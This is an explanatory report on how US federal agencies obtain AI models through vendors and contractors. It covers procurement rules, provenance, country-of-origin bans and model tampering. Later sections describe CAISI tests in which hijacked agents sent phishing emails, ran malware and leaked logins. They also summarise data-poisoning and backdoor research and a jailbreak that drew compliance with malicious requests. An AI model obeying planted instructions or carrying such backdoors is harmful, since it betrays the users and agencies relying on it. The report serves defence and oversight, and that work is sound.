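# Third-party AI in government: risks from outside models, vendor updates and contractor-run platforms

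## How federal agencies get AI models from outside suppliers

US federal agencies mostly use artificial intelligence (AI) built by private companies. An agency that wants software to summarise medical files or answer the public's questions rarely trains its own model. It pays a company to use one, and that company usually depends on others, such as the firm that trained the model, the owner of the computers that run it, and the developer of the interface that agency staff use. The AI supply chain is all the outside data, models, software, computing and services that a deployed AI system depends on. It gives agencies tools that few of them could make, but also exposes them to faults that begin with companies they have never dealt with, on machines their staff cannot inspect.

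Three government bodies shape how agencies buy AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the instructions that agencies follow when buying and using AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central buyer and negotiates prices and terms for other agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a bureau of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and works on ways to test AI systems.

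### Training, weights and running a model

The AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is a large language model, which is stored as a set of computer files. The files hold billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The weights start as random values. During training, the developer's computers give the model a passage of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They then adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to instructions. The files don't include a list of sources, so someone who has the weights cannot look up which documents the developer used.

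Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as an agency's past decision letters. It changes the weights, so test results for the original model may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

Running a model does not change its weights. The computer turns the user's text into tokens, calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Large models need specialised chips for this, which is why most customers send their requests to somebody else's data centre. The software around the model can add standing instructions that the user never sees (a system prompt), attach documents from a search tool, and filter the model's output. Two agencies using the same weights can therefore get quite different behaviour, and a supplier can alter the answers without changing the weights.

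### The chain of suppliers

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), a memorandum that OMB replaced the following year, lists the main kinds of supplier: data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers. Collectors gather text and images, and labelers write or grade examples. Developers train the model. Infrastructure providers, usually cloud companies, rent out the computers that store and run it. Integrators connect the model to an agency's records and existing software, and service providers sell the result as something staff can log in to. Companies often fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, develops models and rents out computing.

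Contracts add a second structure to the technical one. The agency signs with a prime contractor. Subcontractors sign with the prime or with each other, and have no direct duties to the agency unless a contract term passes one down to them. GSA issued a new AI clause for its contracts around the end of September 2026, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. A model developer can be even further removed from the agency, because the prime may be just one of its many customers, all on the same standard terms.

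In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), writing as director of OMB, which sets the rules for federal buying, said that agencies commonly get models through resellers, integrators and platform operators. He wrote that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information to offer. When an agency buys through a third party, he added, both the available information and the chance of fixing the product directly depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

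Agencies usually buy AI as a service. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Most were for services that a vendor provides on an ongoing basis. GAO picked the 13 for variety, so the sample does not give a government-wide percentage, but the reasons officials offered would apply widely. Models need continual checking after purchase, and officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems thought the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. A senior General Services Administration official compared the market to search engines in the early 2000s, when a buyer could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

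An agency that rents a model can switch to a better product more easily, but it has no copy of the model that produced its results and cannot study it later.

Agencies sometimes get AI they did not ask for. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot that GSA had not required. GAO noted that agencies can get upgrades faster this way, but that a purchase without AI terms carries more risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, a decline in reliability over time. Contractors may also decide on their own to use AI while doing other work for an agency, so the agency receives AI output without having bought any AI.

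### Five delivery routes

The same model can reach an agency in several ways. The most direct is a programming interface, which lets the agency's software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. Developers sell finished chat applications in much the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026 through its ChatGPT Enterprise product (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). That product had clearance from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. GSA negotiates prices for such purchases under its OneGov programme. Its ChatGPT deal runs through 2028, and agencies pay according to how much they use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). For Anthropic's Claude models, agencies get 40 per cent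 off usage charges with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

On a cloud marketplace, a cloud company offers models from many developers and runs them on its own machines. The agency manages its account, billing and security settings through the cloud company, so a marketplace is convenient for an agency that already keeps its data there.

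A contractor-run platform puts another company between the agency and the model company. The contractor builds the application, chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. The Defense Department used Claude this way through its contract with the software company Palantir, according to Wall Street Journal reports cited in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An agency can also take on this role, as GSA does with USAi, a shared platform that gives other agencies access to several companies' models. GSA began charging for the service in September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GAO found that GSA tests the models on USAi and limits by contract how vendors can access the chats. A small agency probably gets better protection through USAi than it could negotiate alone,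 but it then depends on GSA as well as on the model companies.

Agencies also get AI through routine upgrades to ordinary software, such as when a word processor or video-meeting tool gains a writing or summarising feature. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which sets out OMB's current buying rules, exempts common commercial products of this kind if they are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. The exemption is sensible for a spelling checker, but it also means a model can start handling agency text without anyone having reviewed it as an AI purchase.

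Last, an agency can download an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone copy the weights but keeps the training data and code private. (A fully open model comes with all three.) The agency runs its copy on its own machines, so no supplier can alter or withdraw that copy. But it needs the chips and people who can install, test and repair the system. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers was a problem.

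The table compares the routes on four points. Its entries are inferred from where the model runs and who has an account with whom, and a particular contract can change them. "Logs" means stored records of requests and answers.

| Route | Who can see the training data | Who can change the model | Who can read the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct programming interface | The developer | The developer | The developer, within its terms; the agency for whatever its own software records | The developer; the agency can stop sending requests |
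| Cloud marketplace | The developer | The developer makes new versions; the cloud company decides which to offer | The agency, through its cloud account; the cloud company, within its terms | The cloud company or the developer; the agency can stop sending requests |
| Contractor-run platform | The developer | The developer changes the weights; the contractor changes instructions, filters and the choice of model | The contractor; the agency if its contract provides for access | The contractor, its cloud company or the developer; the agency can stop using the platform |
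| AI embedded in ordinary software | The developer | The software vendor, or the developer behind it | The software vendor; the agency sees what the product's settings expose | The vendor; the agency only if the product has an off setting, or by giving up the product |
| Open weights on the agency's machines | The developer, or everyone if the model is fully open | The agency, by fine-tuning or replacing its copy | The agency | The agency |

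An agency usually cannot see a model's training data, even if it runs its own copy. Under any of these arrangements it can stop using the model, though it may lose the whole product if the AI is embedded in one. Only an agency that runs its own copy can be sure of keeping the model running. Each additional company in the supply chain is another that can end the service.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how agencies should apply the legal definition of a federal record to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. Agencies may therefore have a legal duty to manage some of the material on a contractor's servers, including logs. OMB's rules also require contracts to bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. An agency without access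 to the supplier's systems has little means of checking whether the vendor complies.

### How much AI agencies use, and who built it

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 statute require most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. This unit is loose enough that one product can appear several times under different offices, and a chatbot with thousands of users can appear once.

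GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI use cases at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Of these, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, rose from 32 to 282.

The newest inventory covers 2025 and lists 3,611 use cases, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do not report. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase over 2024 as 105 per cent, and Brookings gives it as 69 per cent, because they start from different totals for 2024. The higher rate uses a count of 1,757, and the lower one fits the 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI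 use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started listing research uses and had not changed its work much. About half of the use cases, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from vendors, because most entries don't identify who developed the system. Among the 1,600 or so that do, Brookings found that contractors had built about 63 per cent, alone or together with agency staff. The share was 72 per cent for fully deployed systems and roughly half for those not yet deployed. Newer projects may rely more on agency staff, or agencies may be able to build prototypes but need a vendor to put them into service. The data fit both explanations.

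These percentages probably understate dependence on outside models. On OMB's form, agencies report whether they bought the *system*, had it built under contract or developed it in-house. Federal employees who write their own chatbot around an outside model can truthfully answer "in-house".

The inventory also undercounts everyday chatbot use, because OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code. Government Executive counted 102 individually listed use cases that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that use Claude. Yet more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, an OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop. More than 70 per cent of staff at the government's personnel office use large language models, according to *OPM to Expand AI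 Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026).

Much of this is office work, but agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 use cases "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. OMB uses that term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people.

### An example: the claims assistant

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI assistant to help decide disability claims. Real agencies use AI for similar work. The Automated Decision Support system at Veterans Affairs helps assess veterans' claims, and 17 of the Social Security Administration's 2025 AI use cases, just over half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

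The agency has one contract, with a prime contractor that runs the assistant on its own platform. Before launch, an agency official signed an authorization to operate, formally accepting the security risk of running the system. When a claims officer opens a file, the platform collects the applicant's forms and medical records, and a subcontractor's tool turns the scanned pages into text. The platform adds its standing instructions and sends everything to a language model. A separate developer trained the model, which runs on a third company's cloud, and the contractor pays to use it there. The model returns a summary and a suggested next step, which the officer reads before deciding the claim.

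| Link | What the agency controls | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own office | Which staff use the assistant, which claims and records go into it, how closely officers check the summaries, and the final decision | Nothing |
| The contractor's platform | Whatever the contract specifies, such as features, reports and access to logs | The standing instructions, the filters, and which model and version to use |
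| The subcontractor's scanning tool | At most a right to approve the subcontractor | How the tool works and when it changes |
| The cloud company | Indirectly, which clouds are acceptable, through its contract with the prime | Which model versions stay on offer, capacity, and repairs after an outage |
| The model developer | Nothing directly | Training data, weights, new versions, terms of use and retirement dates |

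Suppose the summaries begin to leave out applicants' second medical conditions. Officers can notice the omission only if they check the file. The contractor might have shortened its instructions to the model, the developer might have released a new version, or the scanning tool might be dropping pages. The agency can tell its staff to stop using the assistant immediately, but it has to ask the contractor to find the cause. The contractor can inspect its instructions and, if it kept the logs, run last week's claims again and compare the answers. Neither the agency nor the contractor can examine the model's weights, so if the fault lies there, both have to wait for the developer, with which the agency has no contract.

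## What a buyer can learn about a model's origin and training data

The benefits agency in the example has no contract with the developer of its model, but it can at least ask about the model's provenance, the documented history of where the model and its training data came from and who changed them. A full history would list the websites, books and databases the developer collected, the filters it applied, any earlier model it started from, and every company that trained the model further.

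Provenance is separate from data quality, the legal right to use the data, and integrity, which means that nobody has altered the model or planted unwanted behaviour in it. A developer might be able to prove that all its medical text came from 1970s textbooks, but that text would be a poor basis for summarising a modern disability claim. A developer can also know exactly which novels it copied and still have had no permission to use them. A well-documented source can still contain poisoned data, though good records help investigators trace tampering.

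### Why the history is usually incomplete

Much training text comes from the web, where developers run programs that copy billions of pages. Few of these pages have reliable information about who wrote the text or where it first appeared. One news article may appear on hundreds of sites, sometimes in edited form. Developers then strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates and filter for quality, and can easily lose the link between a passage and its web address. Even a careful developer may have a list of sites and dates but not know who wrote most of the text.

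Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, makes the history of training data harder to trace. The developer can record which model wrote the text and with what instructions. But that model's own training data shaped what it wrote, so the full history depends on another company's records, which the developer may never have seen.

Companies also build models directly on other models. They fine-tune a downloaded model, merge the weights of several, or train a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The two committees investigated for seven months, requested documents from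 Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the Cursor coding tool), and received classified briefings, but still concluded that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. A contracting officer who has only a questionnaire will probably learn less about a model's origin than the committees could.

A buyer cannot fill the gaps by examining the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. The model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the text takes up 60,000 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. The text is more than 400 times as large, so the weights cannot hold a full copy of it. Training also blends the effect of each passage with the effects of all the others, and nobody can reverse the process to recover the passages.

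Models memorise some text, mostly passages that appeared many times in training. If a tester types the opening of a passage and the model returns the rest word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. It does not show which website the passage came from, and a failed attempt does not show that the passage was absent. Asking the model who made it is also unreliable, because the reply is predicted text too. If the model was trained on ChatGPT's answers, the reply may be that OpenAI built it.

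### What developers publish

A buyer cannot learn a model's history from the model itself, so the buyer depends on what the developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The researchers had asked 23 companies for reports on their practices, and seven of the 13 developers wrote one. For the other six, including Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

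Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company got it (from public websites, its own users, licences, paid workers or other models), three cover how the company processed it, and five cover properties such as its size, its mix of languages and whether outsiders can access it. The standard is modest. For each way of acquiring data, a company can earn one point by naming its top five sources, even if it leaves a very long list of others unnamed.

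Companies' average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they had previously published.

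IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose far more than most do. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, averaged about five times as many points for data, computing and other inputs as the other nine, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon are in a middle group that averages 36. DeepSeek, in the same group, scored 32, and xAI, an American company, scored 14. A buyer would find out roughly as little about training data from most of the big American suppliers as from DeepSeek.

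The scores measure what companies publish and do not guarantee that it is true. They also show that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to anyone who chooses a model by its test results, because a high result may partly reflect memorized test material.

### What agencies must ask for

Federal agencies can ask for more information than the public gets. Vought's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, lists what they must request when they buy a language model. The memorandum carries out an executive order that requires such models to be truthful and politically neutral, and it covers a model's origin only where that affects truthfulness or neutrality.

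For every purchase, an agency must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary document from the developer;
- guides and tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

Only the second item can cover training data. A data card would describe that data, but the memorandum accepts any of the three kinds of card and notes that vendors rarely produce all three. A vendor could meet the minimum with a model card that describes training in one paragraph.

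An agency that decides it needs more, for instance because the public will use the model, can also ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, what standing instructions and filters the model has, and how it scored on tests for bias. It can ask what training or development took place outside the United States and in which country, and whether the model was changed to satisfy another government's rules. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask about the vendor's own fine-tuning and filters. This enhanced level is optional, and even at this level the memorandum does not include the sources of the training data among the items to request. The items are examples, so an agency could probably add that question. But Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as weights, and a vendor could argue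 that its source list is just as sensitive.

Oddly, the memorandum sets a higher documentation standard for the government's own models. An agency that develops a language model should document how it trained the model, while a vendor's model card may cover training in a few lines.

The requirements do not apply to a model that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, although the agency should still check it before use. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and AI that a contractor chooses to use for administrative work. It does cover AI built into other software, so an agency buying a records system with a chatbot inside must ask about the chatbot. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

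Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Agencies need to amend an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", though no later than when they extend it. Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer of the health department, was more positive. He told Federal News Network that the memorandum gives buyers backing to ask harder questions about provenance, but he wondered how agencies would audit a model without an explicit audit policy.

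An evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, supports Hickok's point about vendors. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model performed as well as American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance, included some that are not public, and found the model about eight months behind. Both sets of results may be accurate, but a developer can choose tests on which its model does well, and an agency that sees only the vendor's documents sees only the more favorable results.

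Departments have since turned the memorandum into instructions for their own buyers. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in a May acquisition letter. The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance describes compliance as mandatory and includes three templates. The office that needs the model uses one to select the disclosures it wants. Another provides wording that tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk of the purchase. The templates should save contracting staff from writing their own questions, but an attachment repeats OMB's warning that a contractor further from the developer will generally have less information to share.

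### Country of origin as a test of trust

A buyer who cannot get a model's history may judge it by its country of origin. New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), and Texas had already acted. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. DHS did not disclose the order until October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026).

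The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026), which could include a contractor's product that contains a DeepSeek model. Private companies can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), so agencies have to find out which of their suppliers do. Udinmwen (2026) describes this as a major tracking challenge in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, not other Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

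The argument for judging a model by its country goes roughly like this:

1. A government can press developers on its territory to shape their models or hand over customers' data.
2. The effects of that pressure can reach an American agency that uses the model.
3. The agency's tests could miss them.
4. The agency can find out a model's country more easily than it can check the model.

If all four claims hold, an agency should refuse models from hostile countries even when they test well.

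The claim about government pressure is plausible for China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Companies that depend on this support would struggle to refuse an official request, but that doesn't show that anyone has used this financial leverage to plant something in a model.

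Whether the pressure reaches an American user depends on how the agency gets the model. If staff use DeepSeek's own service, the company receives whatever they enter. DHS cited a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). If an American company runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the developer does not automatically receive what staff enter. The downloaded weights still carry the model's behaviour, and CAISI has some evidence about that behaviour.

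In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-language claims assistant would rarely be affected, but a service for Chinese-speaking applicants might be. These tests covered only the Chinese party's narratives, so they cannot show whether American models have a similar slant towards Washington's.

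The 2025 comparison found larger differences in security. One test examined whether agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending email, could be hijacked by instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. When this was used, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

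Those are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's 2025 models away from an agency's email, but they turned out to be a poor guide to how easily Chinese models in general can be hijacked. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers picked the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and tried it in 12 combinations of task and place to hide the attack, such as an email or a calendar entry. The attack never hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of automatically generated attacks than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

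CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, and cautioned that the same model might give different results through another company's service, especially on security. Its findings therefore apply to the weights, and a contractor that uses a copy hosted by another company needs to test the service it buys.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese models can also differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a fair concern about models from any country, because the same tests could miss hidden behaviour in an American model. An agency must therefore judge who would want to plant such behaviour and who had the chance. The developer's country is relevant, since a federal agency has more reason to distrust a developer under Beijing's authority than one in California. But country is less useful as reassurance, because outsiders can also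 try to poison an American developer's training data.

An agency may struggle to find out where a model came from. A ban works on suppliers that say what they use, but does little about a renamed model inside a subcontractor's tool. Contractors also have a growing financial reason to use Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost on average. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven sets of tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price. Across the seven sets, V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

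The cheaper models were still less capable than the best American ones. CAISI places models and tasks on a single scale, so that a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's model completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Summarising a claim file is much easier than these tasks, so a contractor may see no reason to pay for a more capable model.

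On this evidence, a model's country of origin is a good reason to keep government data off a foreign developer's servers and to test the model more thoroughly before using it. But an agency cannot tell how secure a particular model is from where it was developed.

### An American model with a Chinese base

Suppose an American firm downloads Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and fine-tunes it on 100,000 sample summaries of disability claims written by a third company's model. The firm then renames the result and offers it as "American-made" to the contractor behind the claims assistant.

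The label is partly true, since the firm is American, its staff designed the fine-tuning, and the model runs in an American data centre. But Qwen got its grammar, general knowledge and most of its medical vocabulary from training at Alibaba, which has published little about the data it used and scored 26 on the transparency index. The third company's model generated the sample summaries, and any tendency to leave out second medical conditions could have come from them.

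Which of these facts matters most depends on the agency's concern. To judge whether applicants' records will stay confidential, it needs to know who runs the servers. For political slant or hidden behaviour, the Alibaba base matters most. For the accuracy of the summaries, the synthetic text is probably the first thing to examine. A legal question also arises if the third company's terms forbid customers from training other models on its output. Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* that American developers have long accused Chinese rivals of training on their models' output. If Alibaba had trained Qwen partly on an American model's answers, part of the product's ancestry would run from the United States to China and back, and a label naming one country would be close to meaningless.

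An agency following M-26-04 might not learn any of this. At the minimum level, the firm could provide a model card that covers the model only from its own fine-tuning onward. At the enhanced level, the agency could ask about training outside the United States, which would include Alibaba's work, but the firm might read the question as covering only its own. The firm might also decide that the question about modifications by a vendor that is not the direct developer doesn't apply to it, because it may regard itself as the developer.

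The table lists what the agency could find out if it pushed for answers. The entries are inferences from who holds the files in this example.

| What the agency wants to know | Evidence that would settle it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the firm and its servers are | Company registration and the hosting contract | The agency, through the contractor |
| Whether the model began as Qwen | A comparison of the firm's weights with Alibaba's published ones | The firm, or a tester to whom it gives access |
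| Which model wrote the sample summaries | The firm's training files and its bills from the third company | The firm; the third company can confirm the account's use |
| What Qwen learned from | Alibaba's data records | Alibaba |
| How the finished model behaves | Tests on realistic claim files | The agency, or testers such as CAISI |

Comparing weights is the most promising of these checks. Models that different companies train from scratch start from different random values and end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a tester with both sets of files could quickly recognise a lightly altered Qwen. Heavy retraining or merging would make the match harder to see. The check would not identify the third company's model, because it contributed only text, not weights.

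An agency without the weights can still look for clues to a model's base. Fine-tuned models usually keep the base model's token vocabulary, so if the firm's service reports how many tokens each request used, a tester can check whether the counts match Qwen's. Answers to political questions in Chinese might also point to the base. Neither clue is proof, and a firm that wanted to hide the origin could remove both.

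The outcome matters more if the base is a DeepSeek model, because the DHS order would then probably cover the product. The order is less clear about an American base model fine-tuned on text that DeepSeek's model generated. "Developed using DeepSeek implementations" could describe that product too, and comparing weights would not reveal the connection. The agency could at least check the base model without holding anyone's weights, by asking the firm to let an independent laboratory compare the files in confidence and report only whether they match a published model.

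## Hidden faults and tampering in models trained elsewhere

A laboratory that compares weights can tell an agency that its "American-made" model was built from Qwen, a Chinese model. The comparison does not show whether someone planted unwanted behaviour in Qwen or in the fine-tuned version. A model can also have faults that nobody planted. If a claims assistant leaves out second medical conditions, the agency has a quality problem if the sample summaries it was trained on happened to omit them, and an integrity problem if someone wrote the samples to cause the omission. The officers who read the assistant's summaries would see no difference.

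A backdoor is the hardest integrity fault to find. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase, a name or a date. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

### Where tampering can happen

Tampering can start with data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to make the resulting model misbehave. An outsider can try this without breaking into anything, because anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later copy. The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI on backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and ready-made models it relies on.

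Attackers can also tamper with a model during fine-tuning. Companies often get fine-tuning examples from outside workers or other models, and one dishonest worker could slip in bad ones. Someone can also alter the weights after training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by making small changes to its model, without retraining it. A model with clean training records could therefore still have been altered before a contractor downloads it.

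Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Some file formats store a model partly as instructions for rebuilding it, and a computer follows those instructions when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions so that loading the model runs the attacker's program, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The program runs even if nobody asks the model a question, and it then has access to whatever records and passwords the computer holds.

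A model also needs software libraries, ready-made packages that load the weights, split text into tokens and manage the chips. Most libraries depend on others that different people maintain. An attacker who takes over one of these libraries may be able to read prompts or change answers without changing the weights.

The damage depends on what the model can do. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. A claims assistant that only writes summaries can mislead an officer, but an agent with permission to run programs can do harm before anyone reads its output.

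### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token dataset would have to plant a billion tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times, for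 a total of 72 models.

The researchers planted a narrow behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The researchers then added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the output's perplexity, or unpredictability, rose. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

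The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect it. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

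In smaller experiments on other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The finding by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. An attacker would have to get the pages past the developer's filters, and the best commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In an experiment with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

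Some evidence suggests that the effects of poisoned data can survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and three of four planted behaviours survived. The one that made the model print gibberish survived even at 0.001 per cent. But a claims officer would notice gibberish at once. An attacker would gain more from a model that favours certain applicants, and Souly and colleagues left open whether planting such complex behaviour takes more documents.

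### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A developer can search its training data for gibberish, but people reading the data can't recognize some signals. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to those traits. Nature published the full study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

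The researchers told one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the fine-tuning.

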